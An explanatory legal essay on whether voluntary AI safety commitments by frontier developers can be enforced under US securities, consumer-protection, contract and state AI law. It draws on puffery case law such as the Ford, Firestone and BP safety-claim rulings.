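# When voluntary AI safety commitments become enforceable promises rather than puffery

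## What the commitments are and how a public statement can bind a company

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public statement by a company about its future safety conduct that no law required it to make. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable AI systems, or frontier models, have made many such commitments. They have promised to test models before release, protect them from theft, let outsiders evaluate them and, in some cases, withhold a model if its risks are too great. The pledges that companies made jointly carry no penalty for breaking them.

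United States law can still make some voluntary commitments binding. Companies can be liable for what they tell investors and customers, a promise can create an obligation to someone who relies on it, and some states have begun to require developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Courts won't enforce much of the rest because it is puffery, meaning a statement so vague or so obviously promotional that the law assumes no reasonable person would rely on it.

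### The commitments, 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced pledges from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT). The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists internal and external security testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and public reports on what each system can and cannot do. The pledges were more limited than the announcement made them sound. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* points out that commitments mentioning particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and that the pledges would last only until regulations on "substantially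 the same issues" took effect.

In the next round, which was international, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government published the text on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and more organizations had joined by February 2025. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also agreed to assess risks before deployment and, in the softer wording of the UK government text, "as appropriate, before and during training". Those that had not yet published a safety framework agreed to do so before the following summit in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

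A scaling policy is a developer's published account of which safeguards it says it will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and rewrote it as version 3 in February 2026. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, also published, covers overlapping risks, and Anthropic uses it to comply with California's AI law SB 53 and other regulation. Anthropic keeps the two documents separate on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, and still calls the RSP voluntary.

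On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. Each company is to set up four layers of control (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Internal controls monitor the models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026).

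The commitments had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the White House published some after a meeting with the signatories. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline before any auditor has delivered a finding.

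States and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, between the Accord and its deadlines, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Counts of its signatories differ because the list stayed open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that the text sets no shared risk limits.

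Developers that signed in Paris committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. The sentence promising support for independent evaluation contains the word "appropriate" twice. The commitment that sounds firmest, to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", applies to standards that national authorities have established or recognized, so its force depends on which standards those authorities adopt.

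### Three things "enforceable" can mean

The Accord's signatories promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Suppose one of them still has no auditor in February 2027. The law might respond in three ways, and people who argue about whether voluntary commitments are enforceable often have different responses in mind.

A court could enforce the promise itself by ordering the company to hire the auditor or to compensate someone for the loss caused by not hiring one. Contract law works this way, and so does promissory estoppel, which enforces a promise without a contract when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Both require a particular person with a right to complain. The Accord fits these doctrines poorly because the companies got no stated payment or other benefit in exchange for signing, and no named customer or member of the public has a right to demand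 the auditor. A business customer that had written the same promise into its own purchase contract would have a much stronger claim.

Enforcement could also target a false statement. Suppose the company falsely tells its customers in January that an independent auditor is already at work. Because the wrong is the deception, the remedy is money for the people the company misled or an order to stop misleading them, and the audit may never happen. A company that abandons a commitment and promptly announces the change has not necessarily deceived anyone, so it may avoid this kind of enforcement.

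In 2023, lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine found no compliance mechanism in the White House pledges, but warned that a company that broke them could face enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair and deceptive practices, and the agency had treated broken public promises as violations before.

Statements about the present are easier to test than promises. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that two-party controls protect its model environments. That is a representation, a statement of present or past fact that can be true or false when made, and someone with access to the systems could check it today. On the same page, Anthropic promises that it "will implement additional safeguards" when models reach certain capability thresholds. If it later fails to do so, the failure alone does not show that it was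 lying when it made the promise.

It also matters who made the statement. Chief executives and other senior officers signed the Accord, but the December deadlines come from a White House statement. The Supreme Court held in *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) that, in private suits for securities fraud, the maker of a statement is the person or body with ultimate authority over it. An investor suing over a missed deadline would therefore have a stronger case if the company had repeated the date in its own name.

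Lastly, a legislature could turn the commitment into a legal duty. A regulator would then have to show only that the company had no auditor by the required date, not that anyone had believed the promise or lost money over it. The signatories themselves wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

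These forms of enforcement give companies different incentives. If a company's only legal risk is a suit over a false statement, a cautious lawyer will advise it to make a vaguer statement or none. A statute that requires the company to publish a policy with specified contents partly prevents this, though the company may still have considerable discretion over how demanding its policy is.

### Four terms that decide most cases

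Materiality requires that a statement matter to a reasonable investor's or consumer's decision. For investors, the Supreme Court's test since *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) has been whether there is a substantial likelihood that the fact would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. If a developer falsely claims to have tested whether its main product could help with biological weapons, a court could well find the claim material. A court would almost certainly not find it material that the developer gave the wrong month for its safety team's first meeting.

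Securities fraud requires scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness. An executive who announces that an audit is complete just after reading the auditor's message that work has not begun has scienter, while one who repeats a colleague's honest mistake with no reason to doubt it does not.

Reliance means that the listener acted because of the statement. A hospital relies on a seller's claim that outside experts tested an AI system if it chooses the system because of that claim, but not if its staff never saw the claim. Reliance is easier for investors to prove because, under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts can presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements and that people who bought at that price relied on those statements indirectly. The company may try to rebut the presumption.

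Enforcing a public statement also requires standing, the legal right of a particular person or body to bring a particular claim. A schoolteacher who owns no shares in a developer cannot sue it for securities fraud, however false its safety claims, because the private right to sue belongs to people who bought or sold the securities. Laws that punish false statements to investors are therefore poorly suited to enforcing AI safety pledges, which are largely about dangers to the public, since most of the public has no claim under them.

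### The legal routes

The table lists the main routes under United States law. A prospectus, the document a company uses to offer shares to the public, is part of the registration statement it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | Does intent matter? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud (Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and SEC Rule 10b-5) | Investors who bought or sold the security; the SEC | A materially false or misleading statement in connection with a trade; private investors must also prove reliance and a loss that the falsehood caused | Yes, scienter | Damages for investors; penalties and injunctions in SEC cases |
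| Liability for a prospectus (Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933) | Investors who can trace their shares to the registration statement | A material misstatement or omission in the registration statement when it took effect; usually no need to prove reliance | Not for the company; directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing reasonable care | Damages, with the offering price as a ceiling |
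| Consumer deception (Section 5 of the FTC Act and similar state laws) | The FTC; state attorneys general; consumers under many state laws | A material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer; consumers who sue usually need a loss of their own | Generally no | Orders to stop; refunds or civil penalties where the statute allows them |
| Contract and promissory estoppel | The other party to the contract, or sometimes an intended beneficiary; for estoppel, the person who relied on the promise | For contract, a binding agreement, a breach and usually a loss; for estoppel, a clear promise, reasonable reliance and injustice if the promise fails | Generally no | Damages; occasionally an order to perform |
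| AI statutes (such as California's SB 53) | The state attorney general | A failure to do what the statute requires, such as publishing a safety framework or following it | Generally no, though California excuses reasonable statements made in good faith | Civil penalties |

One sentence can fall under several of these at once, with different results. Suppose a company writes that independent experts test every model before release, and this is false because of a clerical error nobody noticed. On the company's blog, the sentence is unlikely to support a securities fraud claim, since the error is not scienter. In the registration statement for a share offering, the same sentence could make the company liable to buyers who never read it, if it was material. On a product page, it could draw scrutiny from the FTC, which need not prove intent either. The FTC Act gives individuals no right to sue,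 so a customer would have to look to state law.

### Why "actionable" does not mean "liable"

Most rulings on puffery come early in a case, when the company files a motion to dismiss. The judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations for the sake of argument and decides whether they add up to a legal claim. This stage suits puffery arguments because a judge can often decide whether a phrase is too vague by reading it in context, without hearing a witness.

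A ruling that "we put safety first" is puffery means only that the phrase could not support the claim. It does not establish that the company's safety record is good, and usually nobody has yet examined the company's internal documents. If the statement is instead ruled actionable, meaning that it can support a lawsuit, the plaintiff still has to prove that it was false or misleading, along with whatever else the particular legal route requires.

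Private securities suits are especially hard to get past a motion to dismiss. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it misled, and set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court read this to require an inference at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The Act also generally halts discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, while the motion is pending. Investors therefore have to build their case from public documents, press reports and former employees. This is a serious handicap in AI safety cases, because the records that would show whether a developer ran a promised test are mostly inside the company.

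Most securities class actions that survive a motion to dismiss settle, commonly with no admission of wrongdoing, and trials are very rare. When a case settles, the judge never decides whether the company deceived anyone. Surviving the motion still helps the plaintiff a lot, because the company has to start producing its internal records in discovery and settlements tend to get larger.

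## Puffery: statements too vague to be false

Courts excused sellers' exaggerations long before applying the idea to share prices. Judges still quote Judge Learned Hand's explanation in *Vulcan Metals Co. v. Simmons Mfg. Co.* (1918), an appeal by a company that had bought the machines, tools and patents for making a vacuum cleaner and then sued the seller for deceit. "There are some kinds of talk which no sensible man takes seriously," Hand wrote, comparing dealers' talk to the claims of campaign managers before an election. The buyer could recover nothing for general statements about what the cleaner would do, even if the seller knew they were false.

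Hand thought an opinion could be a lie. Anyone who states an opinion asserts that he holds it, he reasoned, so a rule that excuses consciously false opinions excuses consciously false statements of fact. He excused this seller because the buyer was taking over a business and had had every chance to test the machine, which put the two sides on an equal footing. He would have treated a chemist's opinion given to a layman very differently, and he left open whether a manufacturer could talk this way to an ordinary customer.

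One claim did go to a jury. The buyer said it had been told the cleaners had never been on sale, when agents had sold a few, perhaps fewer than 60, in the western states. A buyer who knew about those sales might have asked how they went. Hand ordered a new trial on that claim alone and barred the buyer from relying on anything the seller had said about the cleaner's efficiency, durability or economy.

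### From dealers' talk to "corporate optimism"

By the mid-1990s, several federal appeals courts were using similar reasoning to dismiss securities suits, often under the name "corporate optimism". Hand had asked whether a particular buyer was entitled to rely on the seller, but in securities cases judges usually ask about materiality, meaning whether a reasonable investor would have cared about the statement. Hand's reason for the rule does not carry over very well, since a shareholder can't test a tire or an AI model before buying shares. Judges assume instead that investors have heard so much executive optimism that they ignore it.

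Judge Kennedy, writing for the Sixth Circuit in *In Re Ford Motor Company Securities Litigation* (2004), applied the doctrine to safety slogans. Ford had sold its Explorer with Firestone tires whose treads could separate, and by 1999 it faced 50 lawsuits over injuries and deaths in Explorer crashes. After a recall in August 2000, investors sued, arguing that Ford had praised its own safety while hiding the problem. Kennedy listed thirteen statements, including "at Ford quality comes first" and the claim to be "a worldwide leader in automotive safety", and held them immaterial "even if they were misleading". She treated Ford's stated wish to build "defect-free" cars the same way, because an investor would not read a goal as a report of what Ford had achieved.

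Three years earlier, however, in *Helwig v. Vencor* (2001), the same court let investors sue a company that had said it was "comfortable" with favorable earnings forecasts while its internal predictions were pessimistic. Six judges dissented. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, they thought nobody could prove such an expression of comfort false.

### Four tests that courts run together

Judges use "puffery" for several different defects in a statement, often without distinguishing them. A statement can be too vague, impossible to verify, unimportant to the listener, or harmless in its setting. Courts can usually treat these defects as one because they tend to occur together, but sometimes a statement has only some of them.

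*On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes the Fifth Circuit's definition of puffery in advertising, which covers blustering boasts and claims of superiority so vague that they amount to "a mere expression of opinion". In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit applied the idea to a code of ethics. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the company's code of conduct and then resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation concluded that he had broken it. Investors argued that by promoting the code, the company had implied that Hurd was following it. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational". It told employees how the company wanted them to behave, and no reasonable investor would have read it as a report that they all did. The court also noted that securities regulations call for companies to publish their ethics standards, so publication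 alone could hardly be a special assurance.

A second way to sort statements is by whether evidence could settle them. In *City of Monroe Employees Retirement System v. Bridgestone Corporation* (2005), Judge Oberdorfer wrote that the key is whether a proposition "can be proven or disproven using standard tools of evidence". Whether a sentence counts as fact or opinion matters little under this approach. "We tested this tire at high speed" easily meets the requirement, and "the data support our view of this tire" may meet it too, because a jury can look at the data.

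Whether a statement is material depends on how investors would take it. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), investors sued over the bank's dealings with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The bank had described its risk management as "highly disciplined" and said that it "set the standard" for integrity. The investors argued that a bank's reputation is so important that statements about it must be material. The Second Circuit replied that a bank's reputation can be important without making the bank's statements about it material. The court reasoned that no investor would take such statements seriously because almost every investment bank makes them, and it did not want securities law to cover so many routine statements.

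In theory, a judge should dismiss a case for lack of materiality only when the statement is so obviously unimportant that reasonable minds could not differ. Kennedy repeated this rule in the Ford case, then disposed of the thirteen slogans in little more than a sentence.

Context can make a statement more or less likely to count as puffery. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), Judge Cabranes considered the health insurer Cigna's claims that it had "established policies and procedures" for complying with the rules of Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, and was devoting "significant resources" to compliance. Over the following two years Cigna received more than 75 notices of compliance failures, and in January 2016 the regulator suspended it from enrolling new Medicare members. Cabranes called the company's ethics pamphlet "a textbook example of 'puffery'". The compliance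 statements came from annual reports, a more serious setting, but Cigna had surrounded them with warnings about how complicated and changeable the rules were. Cabranes thought these warnings suggested caution about whether Cigna was complying.

He contrasted Cigna with Jinkosolar, a Chinese solar manufacturer that the same court had allowed investors to sue in 2014. Jinkosolar's prospectus described pollution equipment at its plants and environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day, and stated that the company had received no penalties as of a particular date. A reader could picture a working system from these details and would reasonably expect to hear if it was failing, whereas a reader of Cigna's statements would learn only that the company had policies.

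### Where the tests diverge

The difference between vagueness and verifiability matters most when a company knows that its general claim is untrue. The Second Circuit considered this situation in *Ohio Carpenters Pension Fund v. Norfolk Southern Corp.* (2026), an order without precedential effect. Investors who had bought the railroad's debt sued after one of its trains, carrying hazardous materials, crashed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. They alleged that Norfolk Southern had been making its operations less safe while telling investors that "safety is a way of life" there. The judges responded that a company's knowledge that its statements are false "does not cure their generality".

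The notes' buyers sued under Section 11, which did not require them to prove scienter, but they still lost. They argued that safety was unusually important to a carrier of dangerous cargo, and the judges gave the same answer as in *ECA*. Competing railroads said similar things, which the judges took as further proof that nobody paid attention to such statements.

Norfolk Southern had also said, more specifically, that its board set up a safety committee in 2020 and that it prominently displayed a safety message in its yards. Unlike the slogans, which were too vague to be actionable even if false, these claims could be checked. They were not actionable either, because the investors had not alleged that the committee didn't exist or that the message was missing. A company can therefore sound safe without much legal risk by combining vague slogans with specific, true statements, and the combination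 may leave a stronger impression than either could support.

A statement can also be verifiable but immaterial. If Norfolk Southern had displayed its safety message in only half of its yards, its claim might have been false, but it is hard to imagine an investor selling shares because of that.

### When general praise becomes actionable

*City of Monroe* is the best case for seeing where puffery ends, because it involved the same tires as the Ford case and the same appeals court decided it less than six months later. The defendants were Firestone and its Japanese parent, Bridgestone. Oberdorfer agreed that most of their statements were puffery, including "the best tires in the world" and Firestone's repeated "full confidence" in its product. Such claims were "too squishy, too untethered to anything measurable".

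He reached a different result on a press release of 1 August 2000. Customers had just filed new lawsuits over fatal crashes, and safety groups were calling for a recall. Firestone responded that "the objective data clearly reinforces our belief" in the quality and safety of its tires. According to the complaint, the company had data that contradicted this. In random durability tests in 1996, 18 of 129 tires from its plant in Decatur, Illinois, had failed through tread separation. In another batch from the plant, 31 of 229 had failed. In a third test, 8 of 18 tires had failed, seven of them from Decatur. Tread separations in one model had risen 194% between 1998 and 1999.

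Lawyers often list three circumstances that can turn general praise into an actionable claim: the speaker knows specific facts that contradict it, repeats it to calm people down, or gives it in answer to a direct question. All three were present on 1 August, but also in late July, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked Firestone for comment and the company said that it had "full confidence" in its tires. The court held that answer to be puffery. The press release differed because it mentioned data. Oberdorfer described the sentence as asserting a relationship between data and a conclusion, which a jury could test against the company's records. Because Firestone chose to speak about the data, it had to qualify its claim with the contrary evidence it knew of.

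The Ford case also shows that a statement may be treated as opinion even when it answers a direct question. A Houston television station asked Ford about three rollover accidents, and a Ford manager replied that the Explorer was "an extremely safe and thoroughly engineered vehicle", citing federal safety data on how it compared with similar vehicles. Kennedy treated the reply as an opinion, and the investors had not shown that the speaker disbelieved it. She read the federal data as describing the vehicle, while the investors' complaint was about its tires.

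The Ninth Circuit, however, allowed a suit over reassurances in *Warshaw v. Xoma* (1996), which Oberdorfer cites. The company had made reassuring statements about the safety of a new product after a damaging report, and the court let the suit proceed because the investors alleged that the company had made them to stop shareholders from selling. Judges have since had to decide which safety statements that the oil company BP and the mining company Vale made before their disasters were puffery.

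So the three circumstances are best understood as increasing the speaker's legal risk when a claim has some factual content. They add much less risk to a slogan and, judging by *Norfolk Southern*, may add none in the Second Circuit.

### Goldman Sachs and the share price

All these rulings rest on a judge's view of what investors care about. *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) gave companies another way to contest lawsuits over vague statements, using evidence of how the share price moved. The retirement fund sued after the bank paid a $550 million fine, as Courthouse News reported. It objected to general statements about how Goldman managed conflicts of interest and treated its customers, such as "our clients' interests always come first". The trial court had declined to treat these statements as puffery and dismiss the case.

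The dispute in the Supreme Court was about reliance. A class action usually fails without the presumption of reliance from *Basic v. Levinson*, and that presumption doesn't hold if the statement had no effect on the share price. The shareholders argued that Goldman's slogans had kept the price from falling, not that they had pushed it up. Under this theory, called inflation maintenance, the price drop when the truth comes out shows how much the false statement had inflated the price.

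The inference works well if the later news directly contradicts the earlier statement, but it weakens when the two don't match, as Justice Amy Coney Barrett explained for the Court. Suppose a company says it has faith in its business model and later reports disappointing quarterly earnings. The price may fall sharply, but probably because of the earnings, and nobody can tell whether the earlier statement had been holding the price up. Companies can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that a statement was too generic to distort the price, according to Mann's *Justices send securities class action against Goldman Sachs back to lower court*, but they bear the burden of persuasion. In *Supreme Court Holds That Courts Must Consider All Evidence*, Paul Weiss, which represented Goldman, welcomed the ruling as a "meaningful opportunity" for defendants to defeat class actions.

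When the Goldman case returned to the Second Circuit, the court found too large a mismatch between the bank's generic statements and the specific news that followed, according to Gibson Dunn's *Second Circuit Decertifies Investor Class in Long-Running Class Certification Dispute* (2023). It ordered the lower court to decertify the class. The shareholders, who had claimed more than $13 billion in losses, then agreed to drop the case after thirteen years, according to Faruqi & Faruqi's *Second Circuit Decertifies Class in Goldman Ending 13 Year Saga* (2024).

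A claim can therefore survive the puffery defense at the start of a case and fail years later because the statement was too generic to affect the share price. If a listed AI developer said "we put safety first" and news of a particular failed test followed, there would be much the same mismatch between a generic statement and specific news. The ruling matters less in SEC cases and Section 11 suits, where reliance is seldom an issue.

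### The case against the doctrine

Tushnet, a law professor at Harvard, objects that courts assume "without evidence" that consumers don't rely on puffery. She sees this assumption as a judgment about how consumers ought to behave, and one with distributional consequences, because the losses fall on people who believed what they were told. She was writing about advertising, but the objection applies at least as well to investors. Companies pay people to write these sentences and have lawyers review them before they go into a prospectus, which suggests that the sentences do affect readers.

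Even Hand conceded that dealers' talk does "induce a compliant temper in the buyer", though by a subtler process than persuading him that the claims are true. That is a problem for later judges who treat puffery as something investors ignore. The argument that every competitor says the same thing is also weak, because the repetition might mean that nobody listens, or it might mean that a company that stopped saying it would lose business.

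Defenders of the doctrine note, as Kennedy did, that all public companies praise their products and their objectives. If each slogan were a guarantee, any serious accident would produce a fraud suit built from old press releases, and companies would respond by saying as little as possible or qualifying every remark. Cabranes similarly accused the Cigna investors of trying "to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud". Hand, borrowing from Oliver Wendell Holmes, warned that buyers might later claim that ordinary haggling had included promises about quality that nobody had made.

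This is a good reason to protect an honest company from a suit over "quality comes first" when its tire is defective, but a weaker reason to protect a company that says the same thing while deliberately cutting its safety work, as the investors alleged in *Norfolk Southern*. The scienter requirement already protects the honest company in fraud suits, though not in suits under Section 11. Oberdorfer's approach seems the better compromise because it protects slogans but holds a company to what it says about its evidence. The Goldman approach at least replaces some guesswork with price data, but a statement that merely keeps a price steady produces no movement on the day the company makes it.

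### Five sentences from one developer

Suppose a publicly traded AI developer tests its main model in September 2026. Testers try 2,000 times to obtain dangerous biological instructions, and the safeguards block 1,700 of those attempts. In October, a newspaper questions the model's safety. The company knows the test results and answers with one of the five sentences below.

| Sentence | Is it vague? | Could evidence disprove it? | Would investors care? | What does the context add? |
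|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority." | Yes | Hardly; it sets no measure | Courts would say no | Probably nothing |
| "Our models are among the safest in the world." | Mostly | Only with an accepted way to rank models | Courts would probably say no | More if the company cites a ranking |
| "We have procedures for testing our models before release." | Partly | Yes, if there are no procedures | Perhaps | Little, since it doesn't mention results |
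| "Our test data clearly show that our safeguards work." | "Work" is vague; the claim about data is not | Yes, from the test records | Probably | A lot, because the company is answering doubts and knows of 300 failures |
| "In September our safeguards blocked 1,980 of 2,000 attempts to obtain dangerous biological instructions." | No | Yes, by counting | Probably, for the main product | Little is needed |

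"Safety is our priority" would almost certainly be puffery, even though the company knew about the 300 failures. The claim to be among the safest is close to Ford's claim to lead the world in automotive safety, but small changes in wording could matter. In a 1997 ruling that Oberdorfer cites, a federal court in Georgia let investors sue the airline ValuJet for saying that its safety record was "certifiably among the very best in the airline industry", where "certifiably" suggests that the claim could be verified.

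An investor would face a different problem with the sentence about procedures, which is true because the company has procedures and used them. The investor would have to persuade the court that the sentence implied good results, and Cigna's investors failed with a similar argument. The outcome might differ if the company described its testing teams, equipment and clean record with the confidence and detail of Jinkosolar's statements.

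The sentence about test data closely resembles Firestone's press release. The company could argue that blocking 85% of attempts counts as "working", and a jury might agree. Under *City of Monroe*, though, the investors would probably get past a motion to dismiss, because the company cited its data to calm a public worry and left out the data that caused it.

The dated count leaves the least room for argument. It implies a failure rate of 1%, but the true rate was 15%. If the correct figure later came out and the shares fell, the correction would match the statement, so the company would find it hard to use the Goldman defense. In a fraud suit, investors would still have to prove scienter, and not every error in a precise statement is material. If the safeguards had really blocked 1,978 attempts, the count would still be false, but few investors would care.

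## What courts did with safety claims after industrial disasters

The closest tested precedents for an AI company's claims about catastrophic risk come from oil, mining and aviation, where operations can also kill many people at once. After an accident, shareholders sue, and a judge reviews years of annual reports and speeches to decide which statements could have misled them. Most of the rulings below are by trial courts on motions to dismiss, so the allegations are unproven and the rulings do not bind other judges.

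### BP and the Deepwater Horizon

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, reported in January 2007 that BP had focused too much on personal safety, such as preventing falls, and not enough on process safety, the prevention of explosions and large leaks. BP publicly accepted the panel's advice. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that year, promised to "focus on safety like a laser", and for three years BP kept telling investors that its reforms were going well. On 20 April 2010 its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, causing an explosion that killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig BP leased from Transocean, and the largest oil spill in US history.

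The investors in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation* (2012) challenged 46 groups of statements. In his first ruling on their main complaint, Judge Keith Ellison held that BP's talk of its "commitment to safety" and general "progress" was not actionable, borrowing Oberdorfer's phrase "too squishy" from the Firestone tire case. The investors had plenty of detail about overdue maintenance and ignored warnings, but it didn't help them, because nobody can prove that a company made no progress without knowing what would count as progress.

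BP did worse in court when it cited a specific standard. Hayward, BP's chief executive, said in 2008 that the company was "making good progress in addressing the recommendations of the Baker Panel". The panel's first recommendation was that managers match their message about process safety with their policies and actions, so a court could compare what BP did with what the panel had asked for. Judge Ellison also reasoned that a company that repeatedly reports progress on a promise may be asserting that it is already keeping it.

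The figures in BP's spill plans were even easier to test. In filings with the federal offshore regulator, BP said that it and its contractors could recover about 491,721 barrels of oil a day in the Gulf, and that it could respond to a worst-case spill of 162,000 barrels a day at the Macondo site. The investors estimated that the well leaked 60,000 barrels a day, and seven weeks after the explosion BP was recovering only 15,000. One plan listed a BP wildlife expert who had died several years before BP filed it. BP did not contest the allegation that these statements were false. It argued that investors had not adequately shown that they relied on the filings, but Ellison held that publicly filed documents could affect the share price like other public statements. The same reasoning could apply to a safety document that an AI developer publishes only because a state law requires it.

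The investors also argued that BP could not truthfully claim to manage risk after so many accidents. Ellison replied that this "mistakenly equates risk with falsity". A company in a dangerous industry can have accidents and still manage risk, and the investors had not identified flaws in BP's risk-management system. They had more success with BP's claims about its workers. The phrase "strengthening our safety culture" was too vague, but a BP executive had told Congress that the company did not tolerate retaliation against workers who raised safety concerns. The investors described an engineer whom BP had fired after he complained about out-of-date designs on another rig, and Ellison found that they had adequately alleged that the executive's statement was false.

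Twelve statements survived this first motion. They concerned BP's progress on the panel's recommendations, its ability to handle a spill, and how fast the well was leaking after the explosion. On 28 April 2010, for example, a BP executive gave the public a "best estimate" of 1,000 barrels a day, although BP's best guess in an internal document from the day before was 5,758.

### "Every site" and the rigs BP did not own

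After the investors amended their complaint, most of the new dispute was about BP's Operating Management System (OMS). BP had created OMS in response to the Baker report as a common set of safety rules for the whole company. But a committee that Hayward chaired approved a plan to implement OMS only at sites BP owned and operated, while contractors kept their own safety systems. In early 2010, contractors owned the rigs at six of the seven wells BP was working on in the Gulf.

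BP left this out of its public descriptions. Hayward wrote in the 2008 Annual Review that OMS governed "how every BP project, site, operation and facility is managed", and two months later he wrote that BP would implement it "at each BP site".

BP argued that its safety system covered contractors indirectly, because it compared each contractor's system with its own and used "bridging" documents to close the gaps. Ellison (2013), in *In re BP P.L.C. Securities Litigation*, accepted that BP had not entirely exempted contractors. But BP had told investors about a single framework, and its actual arrangement looked more like a patchwork of supposedly equivalent ones, nearly all written by other companies. He found it plausible that the difference misled investors. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by writing that its safeguards cover "all" its models when they don't cover the versions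 its own researchers use.

The word "all" was not enough to make a statement misleading. Hayward had also said that BP had "begun to implement" OMS "across all of BP's operations", and Ellison held that this was too general to be misleading. He reached the same conclusion about a statement by Hayward's colleague that OMS was a "blueprint for safety" throughout BP, because contractors did receive a blueprint, or minimum standard.

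BP challenged seventeen statements in this second motion, and seven survived.

| What BP had claimed | Statements challenged | Survived | Why the others failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMS covers BP's operations or sites | 13 | 5 | Four were too general; four lacked scienter |
| The Gulf of Mexico completed the change to OMS in 2008 | 3 | 2 | One lacked scienter |
| BP's facilities can respond to spills | 1 | 0 | It lacked scienter |

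Six of the ten failures therefore concerned the speaker's state of mind, and some of the failed statements were worded almost identically to ones that survived. In its annual report for 2009, which Hayward signed, BP called OMS "a single operating framework for all BP operations". Six weeks later, in a sustainability review, it called OMS "a single framework for all BP operations to follow". The investors could sue over the statement in the annual report but not the one in the review, because they had not linked the latter to an executive with scienter.

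Ellison dismissed the claims against Andrew Inglis, who ran exploration and production, even though Inglis also knew that contractors kept their own systems. In that court, knowing a fact and leaving it out is not enough to establish scienter. The investors needed a strong inference that Inglis meant to confuse the market or had an obvious duty to disclose the fact. Inglis had described the system's scope only twice, in 2007 and 2010. Hayward had described it at least seven times, in increasingly strong terms, while presenting himself as the public face of BP's safety reforms.

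Small differences in wording affected the claims about the Gulf. BP stated in its 2008 annual report that the Gulf of Mexico had completed the change to OMS that year, which its lawyer later conceded in court was untrue. BP explained that a "site" in company jargon could be a whole regional unit, so Hayward might have thought the statement was accurate. Ellison found this plausible but no more compelling than the investors' explanation, and under *Tellabs* a claim can proceed when the two explanations are equally compelling. The claim over a similar sentence in the Annual Review failed because the sentence began with "The majority of our operations", which could mean that only most of the Gulf operations had changed over, and because the investors had not tied it to any executive.

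BP also argued that none of the news that drove down its shares had mentioned OMS. Ellison held that the explosion itself could reveal the truth about BP's safety claims, which was enough at this stage. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), however, the Fifth Circuit allowed a class action only for investors who bought after the explosion. It refused one for those who bought earlier because the proposed measure of damages treated them all alike, although some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Investors in an AI developer could face the same difficulty, since it is hard to estimate how much a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe should lower a share price.

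### Two rulings on one dam

On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam, which held back mining waste in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, collapsed and killed 19 people. It belonged to Samarco, a joint venture owned equally by BHP Billiton and Vale. Securities of both parent companies traded in New York, and investors sued both in the same federal court, where two judges ruled five months apart.

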